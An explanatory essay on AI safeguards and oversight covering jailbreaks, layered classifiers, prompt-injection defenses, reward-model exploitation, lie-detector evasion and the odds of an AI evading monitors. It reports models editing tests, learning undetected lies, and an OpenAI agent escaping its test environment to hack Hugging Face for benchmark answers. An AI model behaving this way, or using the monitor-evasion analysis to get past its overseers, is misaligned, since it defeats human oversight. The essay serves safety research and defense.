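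Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access returned the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

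Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. If its account is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing, because a weaker model could have provided the same help. The episode still shows that thousands of hours of testing can guarantee little, since a way around part of the safeguards became known within three days of release.

The government also had no agreed scale for rating such findings. Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, using four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much skill and how many retries it needs, and how easily others can get hold of it.

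Strong safeguards also make a model less useful to ordinary users. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attack that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. When Gleave asked the model how sake is fermented, the system passed the question to a weaker model because the question looked like biology. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut how often this happened by about 85%. Gleave doubts that blocking so broadly can work for cybersecurity, because writing malicious code is too similar to ordinary programming, which is where AI companies earn much of their money.

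### How much do extra layers add?

The strongest systems combine several safeguards, such as refusal training, filters on prompts and replies, and account monitoring. Suppose a system has three safeguards, each of which can block an attack on its own but misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (10% × 10% × 10%). If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

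A small shared weakness is enough to remove most of the benefit of layering defenses. Suppose 1% of attacks fool all three layers, and the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer lets through 10% of all attacks, it lets through about 9.1% of the rest. The share that gets past all three layers is 1% + 99% × 0.091³, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the 0.1% expected if the layers were fully independent. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower it to about 1.0%. An attacker who can search will look for the attacks that fool every layer.

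If three independent layers each let through one attempt in ten, an attacker who learns only whether an attempt succeeded needs 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can also see which layer blocked an attempt, and can beat the layers one at a time, might need only 30, or 10 per layer. Developers therefore have a reason to return the same refusal whichever layer caused it.

Some two-stage systems are built mainly to save money. In Anthropic's system, a cheap first stage checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a more expensive classifier. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the system misses 2% + 98% × 10% = 11.8%, more than either stage alone.

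Cunningham and colleagues tried to make their two stages fail on different attacks. The first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the main model's internal values, and the second reads the text. On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. Gleave is more worried about probes because they depend on the same internal values as the model's other defenses, so an attack that changes how the model represents a request could defeat both its refusal training and the probe. The recorded attacks can't rule this out, since nobody designed them to beat the probe.

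### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Defenses by design don't have to recognize an attack, because they limit what a deceived agent can do.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is designed to protect agents from prompt injection. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. A second model reads emails and web pages, but it can't take actions and can only return information for the program to use. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

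Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address given in some meeting notes, and an attacker has hidden instructions in the notes. The instructions can't add a step, such as deleting files, because the program was complete before any model read the notes. They can still make the second model return the attacker's address. If a rule allows confidential files to go only to addresses from trusted sources, the system would then block the email or ask the user to confirm it.

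On AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. However, somebody has to write the rules, and users who face too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading. The method also works poorly for tasks whose steps can't be fixed in advance, such as when a user tells an agent to do whatever an email asks.

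*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that ranks each input by its source, with the operator at the top and web pages at the bottom. The paper separates what can be proved about the system from what can only be measured. Anything computed from several inputs gets the lowest rank among them, and an action needs a minimum rank. Because mixing inputs can never raise their rank, Shkolnikov proves that no untrusted text can choose or authorize an action. The proof assumes that the operator, the checking software and the labels on the inputs are sound, but not that the language model is trustworthy.

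No such proof covers what the model writes. In the earlier example of a recipe page with a hidden advertisement, limits on actions could stop the assistant from sending email on the attacker's behalf, but the advertisement might still appear in the summary. For the same reason, such limits do little against a jailbroken chatbot whose answer is itself dangerous. In Shkolnikov's tests, cleaning up untrusted text before the model used it raised the share of injections that failed from 27% to 94%, or to 87% when the attacker could adapt.

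### Cryptography, where defenders pulled ahead

In cryptography too, code breakers spent centuries defeating ciphers that their makers trusted, including Germany's Enigma in the Second World War. Modern ciphers have done far better. DES, the US standard of 1977, fell mainly because its keys were too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days by trying one key after another. DES's successor, AES, uses keys of at least 128 bits. A 2011 attack on the full 128-bit version is only about four times faster than trying every key.

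Key length is so effective because it costs the two sides such different amounts. With a key of k bits, an attacker who tries every key faces

$$2^k$$

possibilities, while the user's work grows only roughly in proportion to k. Going from 56 bits to 128 roughly doubles the user's work and multiplies the attacker's by 2⁷², or nearly five billion trillion. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, developers who doubled their spending on adversarial training forced attackers to spend less than twice as much.

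Cryptographers have this advantage partly because they can choose a calculation that is easy with the key and seems hard without it. "The right key" also has an exact definition, unlike an image label such as "cat".

The other part of the advantage came from decades of public attack, which most proposals did not survive. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a scheme proposed to resist attacks by quantum computers, in about an hour on one processor core, after it had passed years of expert review. A field can therefore have many broken proposals and still produce a few very strong ones. Cryptography's success is also limited, because attackers can often steal a key or exploit a bug in the surrounding software instead of breaking the cipher.

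### The lattice results of November 2026

Most ciphers are only assumed to be hard to break, and a better method could overturn that assumption. Two new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the assumed difficulty of lattice problems, which involve finding particular points in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. Governments want users to adopt these standards because a large quantum computer could break older systems.

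On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results found by an internal Claude model. One describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack, a quantum algorithm, solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

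As an illustration, one attack might take 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, and another 2 raised to the power (log₂ n)². At n = 1,024, the first takes 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and the second 2¹⁰⁰, which is still far too many to carry out. Doubling n raises the second figure to 2¹²¹, multiplying the attacker's work by about two million. That is a much smaller gain for the defender than against the first attack, but still far better than anything adversarial training has achieved. The real algorithm takes a different number of steps from this example, and only a detailed estimate can show whether it threatens a particular standard.

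The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised users to continue moving to the new standards. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in the standards.

The results reduced confidence in some structured lattice problems but did not make any standard easy to break, and the three supporting papers show that AI can also strengthen the defender's case. Defenders usually respond to a better attack with a longer key or a different cipher, but replacing cryptography across the world's software takes years, and AI may find new attacks faster than that. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret may reduce the defenders' lead further, because those weaknesses affect cryptography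 already in use.

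## What is the argument that the record carries over to conflict between AI systems?

In nearly all the attacks so far, people chose the target, even when an AI wrote the prompts. Gleave argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the same weaknesses matter most inside AI development itself, where one AI system trains or checks another. The argument has three premises:

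- Machine-learning systems are exploitable by default.
- Most plans for making advanced AI safe rely on helper systems to train or check a main system.
- A main system with the ability and the incentive to exploit a helper will do so.

If all three are true, the main system will end up satisfying the helper instead of doing what its developers want. The developers may not notice, because they were relying on the helper to tell them.

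### Helpers and main systems

The main system is the one that acts in the world, for example by answering users or writing software. A helper stands in for human judgment while developers train or supervise the main system. A common helper is the reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies and predicts how much a person would like a new reply. Developers use one because training needs ratings for far more replies than people can rate. Monitors are helpers too, and so are tools that inspect a finished model for hidden flaws.

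Gleave used "exploitable by default" to mean that an attacker with moderate resources could break any machine-learning system that does more than a trivial task. As of March 2023, he knew of no such system that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Ordinary software also has flaws, but few attackers can find a serious one in a major operating system. Breaking a machine-learning system was often easy. The Go results weakened the hope that the problem would disappear once systems became good enough.

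Whether a main system exploits its helper depends on its ability and its incentive, and it can have one without the other. Ability depends on computing power and information. A main system may have only rough information about the likely checks, or it may be able to query the helper or even see the helper's weights. The incentive is strongest when the helper's output is the training signal. It can also arise when a main system has long-term aims of its own and infers that somebody is likely to test it.

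Gleave rated five approaches this way. The ratings are his own judgments, not measurements.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation with amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

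Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work that is too complex for them to check alone, for example by having two models debate. It is meant to stop the system that produced the work from fooling a person, but it fails when an output fools both the person and the AI assisting them.

Imitation learning trains a model to copy examples of human work. The model has little to gain from anyone's mistakes, but its ability stays close to the human level. Amplification is meant to raise it further. The model splits a hard question into parts and asks copies of itself to answer them, and developers train a new model on the combined answers. The copies could easily exploit one another because they share the same weaknesses, but they gain nothing by asking questions that make the others fail.

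An auditing tool supplies no training signal, so the incentive to fool it is indirect. If an expensive model fails one audit, the company will probably adjust the training and try again rather than scrap the model. Suppose every version of a model has the same flaw, and each audit has an independent 90% chance of catching it. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the company will release that version. This can happen even if no version is trying to deceive anyone.

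### Exploitation without an attacker

The adversary in this argument may simply be the training algorithm. Reinforcement learning runs much the same loop as attackers of language models do, with the reward model providing the scores. Suppose one reply in 10,000 triggers an error in the reward model and gets an undeserved top score. A person who reads a few hundred replies will probably see none of these, but training that samples a million will produce about 100, and rewarding each one makes similar replies more common.

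*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes an experiment in which a fixed random rule scrambled each of a model's replies before the reward model scored it. The score was the only feedback the model received. At first the scrambled replies averaged −18.15, and about 1% of them scored higher than GPT-5's normal answers. By the end of training they averaged +43.78, compared with +17.48 for GPT-5's answers, and all of them scored higher than GPT-5's. The researchers were trying to fool the reward model, and they did it without a special attack algorithm.

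*Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a failure that is harder for a person to spot than gibberish. It occurs in process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. The paper reports that models trained on these scores came close to a perfect score while the accuracy of their answers stopped improving, and that some of the gain in score came from changes in style. It also cites earlier research in which larger reward models delayed this kind of decline but didn't prevent it.

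People can make the same mistakes as reward models. Gleave mentions a training process that learned to make an object look grasped when it wasn't.

### Two warnings from attack researchers

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) compares reward models to classifiers under attack. It argues that if one network defines a goal and another has to maximize it, the second can score higher by finding the first one's errors, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples. The paper calls for reward models that withstand this pressure and for regular tests to find loopholes.

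They also called for better monitors to flag deception and other unexpected behavior. As a warning, they described digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" whenever a monitor was testing them and behaved differently afterward. This happened because selection favored the organisms that passed the test. Nobody designed them to cheat, and they were far too simple to plan.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini later advised alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, "Because if it is, you're going to lose." If solving a new problem would also solve adversarial examples, the new problem is at least as hard, and thousands of papers have not solved adversarial examples. For example, a monitor that must recognize every harmful action, including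 any designed to fool it, has to meet the same standard as an image classifier that no altered picture can fool.

Gleave asked Carlini in the same session whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might be, because text offers an attacker far fewer possible inputs. But while he could test an image defense in two days, he doubted anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. An effective defense might therefore exist without anyone being able to confirm it.

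Carlini also argued that attacks are worth studying even where no attacker exists, because if somebody who is trying to make a system fail can't do it, the system won't fail by chance either. But an attacker may find a failure that ordinary training would never reach, so a list of broken defenses isn't enough by itself to show that main systems will exploit their helpers.

There may also be ways to avoid the hard problem. Gleave describes a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block when certain stickers are on road signs, and −10 for crashing. An attacker with stickers can waste the passenger's time but can't raise the score for a crash. A helper that makes many small errors might be good enough if it is reliable about disasters.

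He therefore prefers what he calls fault-tolerant alignment, which means designing the training so that it still works when a helper has flaws. Developers could use several unrelated kinds of helper, so that if the main system fools one, another still raises an alarm. They could also restore an earlier version of the main system each time they improve the helper, then repeat the training. The helper would then only have to avoid falling for the same trick twice, and a large difference between the retrained system and the one it replaced would suggest that the replaced one had been exploiting a mistake.

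### Three futures

Gleave also asked what would happen if the weaknesses lasted. He counted adversarial robustness as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system that an opponent could always trick into giving up 10% more in a trade would still meet this low standard. He then gave odds for when robustness would be solved, relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy.

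| Robustness is solved | Gleave's probability, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

The 20% reflects the chance of a breakthrough, or of gradual progress as systems become more capable. Gradual progress would leave helpers open to attack for some time, but people could still check much of the work themselves.

Gleave thought the solution would more likely come afterward. Once much of the economy depends on AI, companies and governments will have a strong reason to pay for robustness, and AI can do some of the research. Attackers would benefit from the same advances, but defenders could still gain a lasting advantage, as they did in cryptography. The danger comes earlier, while developers are using vulnerable helpers to train the first transformative systems. Cutting those systems off from the internet would keep out human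 attackers, but it would not stop a main system from exploiting its own helper, because the two have to interact. By Gleave's estimates, the chance that the first transformative systems will be exploitable is 80% (45% + 35%).

If robustness is never solved, the helper problem remains, and a different kind of conflict becomes possible as well. A well-behaved AI system could still be tricked by a hostile government, or by another AI system, into acting against its owner. Gleave considered three ways this could go:

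- AI systems constantly exploit one another.
- Each side holds back because it fears retaliation, as with nuclear weapons.
- The systems or their owners agree not to attack, perhaps by changing the systems so that they provably can't attack others that have signed up.

He considered deterrence unstable. Few countries have nuclear weapons, and others can usually see where a missile came from. A cyberattack is much harder to trace, and far more groups can carry one out. Suppose an attacker gains 2 units from an attack but loses 10 if the victim identifies it and retaliates. An attacker with a 90% chance of being identified loses 7 units on average, while one with a 10% chance gains 1.

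An agreement would avoid this problem, but each side would need to verify that the others had changed their systems. Gleave also thought that one AI system might get so far ahead that it could defend itself against all the others. That would concentrate power dangerously, though he thought it might be better than constant conflict. He acknowledged that conflict between AI systems might mostly move wealth around instead of destroying it, which would make even the first outcome less harmful than war.

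This part of the argument is much more speculative than the part about helpers. It assumes that AI systems will be powerful and widespread, that no technical defense will be good enough, and that the systems' owners will be willing to attack one another.

### Are systems still exploitable by default?

The 2021 paper, Gleave's essay and Carlini's talk all predate the models of 2025 and 2026. Since then, the best-protected chatbots have become much harder to break. Gleave later estimated that a determined expert needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak in them. This doesn't match his earlier description of an attacker with moderate resources, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that a well-resourced attacker can eventually succeed.

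His view has changed too. In September 2025, The Cognitive Revolution introduced *Full-Stack AI Safety* as a "cautiously optimistic" conversation with him about why layered defenses might work. By 2026 he thought defenders were ahead on jailbreaks that seek detailed help with harmful tasks.

His main reason, that such a jailbreak has to keep working over a long exchange, doesn't apply to a reward model, which gives each reply a single score. One wrong score is enough to reward a bad reply. The gibberish experiment suggests that at least some reward models were still easy to fool in 2026. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier published tests which found that AI monitors can also be misled. So the first premise has weakened for the safeguards that companies put in front of the public, but there is less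 reason to think it has weakened for helpers.

### Do developers still rely on helpers?

In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic outlined how it might align an early system with the abilities of a human expert in some important fields. The training would combine human preferences, preferences generated by AI models, rewards for good outcomes, and current forms of scalable oversight. Audits at several points would be the main protection against mistakes. The researchers thought this work could almost entirely remove the risk of unknowingly giving a misaligned system of that level the chance to do severe harm. Gleave had rated scalable oversight as high-risk and audits as fairly low-risk, so by his ratings the plan relies mainly on one of the safer kinds of helper. Repeated audits would be less useful, though, if developers kept adjusting the training until the system passed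 one.

Rewards based on outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, don't require an AI helper, but models can exploit them too. In the 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave pointed out that models had been cheating on tests for years, for example by editing the tests meant to check their code. He saw the same behavior in an OpenAI agent that escaped from its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a benchmark.

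OpenAI had removed the agent's cybersecurity safeguards for the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and Gleave concluded from the public information that OpenAI had no internal monitoring that caught it. The incident is evidence that a capable system may go to great lengths for a good score, but it doesn't show that such a system can beat a monitor, because there seems to have been no working monitor.

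### Does the main system exploit the helper?

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the third premise directly. They gave small language models background information and a question that tempted them to lie. In one scenario, an app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asked whether anything unusual had happened. A reply counted as a lie if it contradicted the background information.

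The helper was a lie detector that read a model's internal values. Simulated raters, meant to behave like people who are easily fooled, preferred a lie unless the detector flagged it. Flagged replies went to a more careful rater who preferred the truth. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

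$$2(1-t)-t = 2-3t$$

This is less than the 1 point for honesty whenever t is above one third. With a detector that catches 90% of lies, such a model would average −0.7 points. But a model that learns which lies get past the detector earns 2 points every time, so honesty is never the best possible strategy.

The models sometimes learned to be honest anyway. Those that learned from a fixed set of replies lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors. Some that wrote their own replies during training and could explore freely ended up lying more than 85% of the time and evading the detector. But models that explored also became honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if training strongly penalized them for drifting from the original model.

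The penalty works by making rare behavior expensive to learn. Suppose an exploit scores Δ points more than every other reply, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best strategy under the standard form of the penalty then satisfies

$$\text{new odds of the exploit}=\text{original odds}\times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model would use the exploit one time in a million and Δ = 1. The trained model then uses the exploit about 2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05. A modest change in one training setting can therefore determine whether the main system exploits its helper, although a strong penalty also limits how much useful behavior the model can learn.

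Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest model's replies and 14% of the largest model's. The researchers hadn't known whether the rate would rise or fall with model size, because larger models make better detectors possible but may also get better at exploiting them. When they replaced the careful raters with an automatic low score for flagged replies, there was no statistically significant rise in lying.

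But 14% is still a lot for a detector meant to miss 1% of lies. If a model's lies were like the ones used to calibrate the detector, even a model that lied in every reply would get only 1% of its replies past it. Probably either training had favored lies that the detector missed, or the detector worked less well on the models' own wording. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that a detector trained on one kind of material could wrongly flag too many truthful replies on another to be practical.

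These results contradict the strongest version of the third premise. A main system with an incentive to exploit a flawed helper doesn't always learn to do so, and developers can influence the outcome.

Developers can also correct the helper during training. If people keep rating new replies, they will give low ratings to tricks that fooled the reward model, and the reward model will learn from those ratings. On this view, a weak helper mainly means that developers need more human ratings. Gleave accepts that such correction is fairly easy as long as people recognize the trick in time. He worries that the main system may find new tricks faster than people can rate them, and that people won't recognize tricks in work too complex for them to judge. Repeated attempts to fix KataGo ran into the first problem, even though any Go player could see what had gone wrong.

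Both lie-detector experiments tested how training changes models that aren't known to have plans of their own. The detector affected only the ratings used in training, and the models had no chance to study it or deliberately test it. A capable model with its own aims might search for weaknesses more efficiently than the training algorithm, but it would have to avoid getting caught while searching.

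## How would the attacker's situation differ inside a monitored system?

A researcher who attacks a published defense can usually run a private copy, study how it works and fail thousands of times without consequences. A coding agent whose work is checked by a second model might be just as good at finding weaknesses, but it would have to search for them where the people it hopes to deceive could see its attempts. Gleave's argument depends on a system's ability and incentive to exploit its helpers, and monitoring can reduce both.

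If the monitor's approval earns a reward during training, the system practices against the monitor much as a researcher would. This changes once the system is deployed and the monitor's verdicts no longer feed into its training.

### Attempts and feedback

A researcher may need hundreds of thousands of attempts to find an attack that works. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, that got past the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse. It took 660,000 queries and cost $330 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and took 800,000 queries and cost $210 for GPT-5. The classifiers flagged many of these queries, but the team used accounts exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, so many flags would probably have led to a ban.

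A monitored agent couldn't submit 660,000 suspicious pieces of work, but people who expect the attacker's advantage to persist reply that it may not need to. A company might run thousands of copies of an agent for months, so even rare attempts would add up. An attacker may also be able to prepare elsewhere. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting attacks on image classifiers from their sequence of queries, but acknowledged that this method can't detect an attack developed without querying the target. Such an attack still has to transfer to the target, and most of the attack sequences that Jain and colleagues replayed on a different model didn't transfer.

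Researchers also learn a lot from each failure. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker had up to ten rounds against each defended agent, and its feedback could include the defense's explanation of its verdict. Nasr and colleagues thought their own search would be little more than guessing if the only feedback were a yes or no. But Davies and colleagues succeeded while learning only whether the classifier had flagged each query. An attacker can therefore make up for poor feedback if it is able to make more attempts.

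A monitor can also give no feedback, by recording its verdict and letting the work continue. *Blacklight* (2020), which describes a detector for attacks on image classifiers, also considers returning misleading answers, though the defender must then avoid giving valid answers to real attacks. With a silent monitor, harmful actions go ahead, and reviewers may discover them too late. Blocking an action prevents the harm but shows the system which attempt failed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes using both approaches.

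### Knowledge of the defense

Researchers usually give the attacker full knowledge of a defense, but a company can keep a monitored system from knowing the monitor's instructions, its alarm threshold, and the rules for choosing which work gets a closer look. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its update because they could help people misuse its models or would reveal trade secrets. The public can't check these passages, though staff who stress-test the company's claims can read them.

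An attacker may not need to know the details of the monitor. Companies publish the general design of their safeguards, and networks trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses. Keeping the workings of the MELON defense secret, for example, added little protection. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the monitor's security should depend on a secret key rather than on keeping its design secret.

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, built a monitor with such a key. The key determines a random direction w in the space of a model's internal values. The developer gives the model some extra training so that its internal values h point toward w when a reply breaks the rules and away from it otherwise. The monitor then measures how well the two line up:

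$$c=\frac{\langle h,w\rangle}{\|h\|\,\|w\|}$$

The number c is 1 if h and w point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. An attacker who knows the method can practice against a monitor with a different key, but this is poor preparation because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. In 3,600 dimensions, for example, c is typically within about 1/60 of zero.

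Aremu and colleagues set each monitor to flag 1% of harmless replies. Attackers who practiced on copies of the monitors evaded every ordinary monitor at least 79% of the time, and adding a secret key cut the evasion rate by more than half. The attackers never saw the real monitor's verdicts, so their chance of evading it on each query didn't improve as they sent more. But the keyed monitor still missed between 34% and 68% of harmful replies produced by attacks that weren't designed to evade it. These attacks all came from outsiders, and a model trying to hide its own behavior might do better or worse.

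### The penalty for failure

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that researchers measure the cost of attacks wrongly when they count only queries. If someone uploads a picture that a website's filter flags, the site may close the account, while a picture that passes costs almost nothing. The attacker's cost is therefore

$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

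where the Qs count queries, c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. The most economical attack they examined typically used 328 queries, 244 of which the classifier flagged. If a query costs a tenth of a cent and each flag costs the attacker a $1 account, the queries cost 33 cents and the flags cost $244.

Attackers can also adapt to being flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks and cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. However, one redesigned attack that drew 33% to 44% fewer flags needed at least 350 times as many unflagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that attackers can't ignore the cost of unflagged queries when there are millions of them. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

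An AI system that its developer can shut down may lose everything after a single flag. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure is caught with probability d, which ends the contest. After an undetected failure, the attacker is back where it started. Its chance P of eventual success therefore satisfies

$$P=p+(1-p)(1-d)P,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

| Share of failures caught | Eventual success, p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
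|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 17% | 69% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

With p = 1% and no detection, the attacker will eventually succeed, and 1,000 attempts give it a chance above 99.99%. If the monitor catches 5% of failures, the attacker's overall chance of success drops to about 17%. If it catches 50%, the chance is about 2%. Even a monitor that catches 1% of failures roughly halves the attacker's chance, because each attempt is then about as likely to end in detection as in success. A monitor can therefore miss most failures and still be useful, as long as it catches them more often than the attacker succeeds.

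Someone also has to act on the alarm. If a monitor flags half of all failed attacks but reviewers dismiss nine out of ten of those alarms as false, d falls from 50% to 5%, and the attacker's chance of success rises from 2% to 17%.

An attacker may also be able to try again after being detected. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) notes that banning accounts does little when new ones are cheap. Some defenses make attackers use more accounts, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) cites one that can force an attacker to create as many as 65 to copy one model. An AI system can't simply open a new account, but it gets another chance if the company responds to each detection by adjusting the system and putting it back to work. With a 2% chance of success each time, it would have about an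 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

The penalty can also deter a system from trying. With a 2% chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile only if the system would gain about 50 times as much from success as it would lose by getting caught. With a 17% chance, it would need to gain only about five times as much. The penalty deters only a system that can foresee it and cares about it.

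But deterrence makes good behavior harder to interpret. Anthropic's update considers a misaligned model that decides it can't risk getting caught. Such a model might do nothing harmful, or act only in ways that stay unnoticed for many months, so a clean record wouldn't prove that its aims were good. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were following such a strategy without some earlier failure revealing it.

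### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that p and d are the same on every attempt, whatever happened before. This is rarely true of real attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong prompt injection worked on that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

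Such a shortfall can occur because some targets may be much harder than others, or because the attempts may be too similar. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) accounts for differences in difficulty by letting the chance of a successful jailbreak vary from request to request in its model of repeated attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that the supposedly separate attempts in part of its experiment were one attempt repeated. The researchers had to change the target model's settings so that its replies varied, then run everything again.

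Variation in p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, hurts the attacker. Suppose that nine times out of ten the monitor has no weakness the attacker can find, and otherwise each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The average is still 1%, but with no risk of detection, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is now only about 10%. With a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance of eventual success falls from 17% to 7%.

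Variation in d across tasks helps the attacker. Suppose a monitor catches every failure on half of the tasks and none on the other half, so it catches half of all failures on average. An attacker assigned a task at random eventually succeeds about half the time, compared with 2% if the monitor caught half of the failures on every task. A developer who knows only the average detection rate could badly underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

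The attacker may also learn from its failures, which is the strongest reason to catch them early. Suppose its chance of success starts at 1% and doubles after every undetected failure. If each failure has a 5% chance of being detected, the attacker eventually succeeds 77% of the time, compared with 17% without learning. If the chance of detection is 50%, it succeeds only 6% of the time, because detection usually ends the contest before the attacker has learned much.

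Defenders can learn from repeated attempts too. Many attacks send long series of similar images, so a defense called Blacklight stores a compressed fingerprint of each image query and rejects new queries that look too much like earlier ones. Such defenses have cut the success rate of some leading attacks to 0%, but other attacks got past them. The defenses also cause false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are harmless but nearly identical.

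### What counts as success

A jailbreak that researchers count as successful may be of little use to a real attacker. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested jailbreaks that translate a harmful request into a less common language. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when another model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one target, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

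A system pursuing a particular result in the world gains nothing from replies like these. It may have to take many actions without being detected. If each action has an independent 5% chance of detection, a series of ten escapes notice 60% of the time, and a series of fifty only 8%. Actions can also be detected afterward. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used its coding agent against about thirty organizations, and the company later identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

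However, a system inside a company may need only one gap in the monitoring, because some harm takes a single action and can't be undone. A researcher looking for a universal jailbreak needs a method that works on most requests. The system might also be able to wait for a good opportunity, in which case the monitor's average performance would overstate the protection. How much harm a success could do depends on what the system has access to, which the developer controls.

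### What the defender can see and change

The developer has advantages over its own system that a website doesn't have over an anonymous attacker. It can read the system's weights and activations, record everything the system does, and compare the records of all its copies.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts and has a language model review a group once enough suspicion has built up. Ordinary monitors, which judge one conversation at a time, caught only about 20% of cyberattacks whose signs were scattered across many accounts. The grouping monitor detected attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for 99% of traffic.

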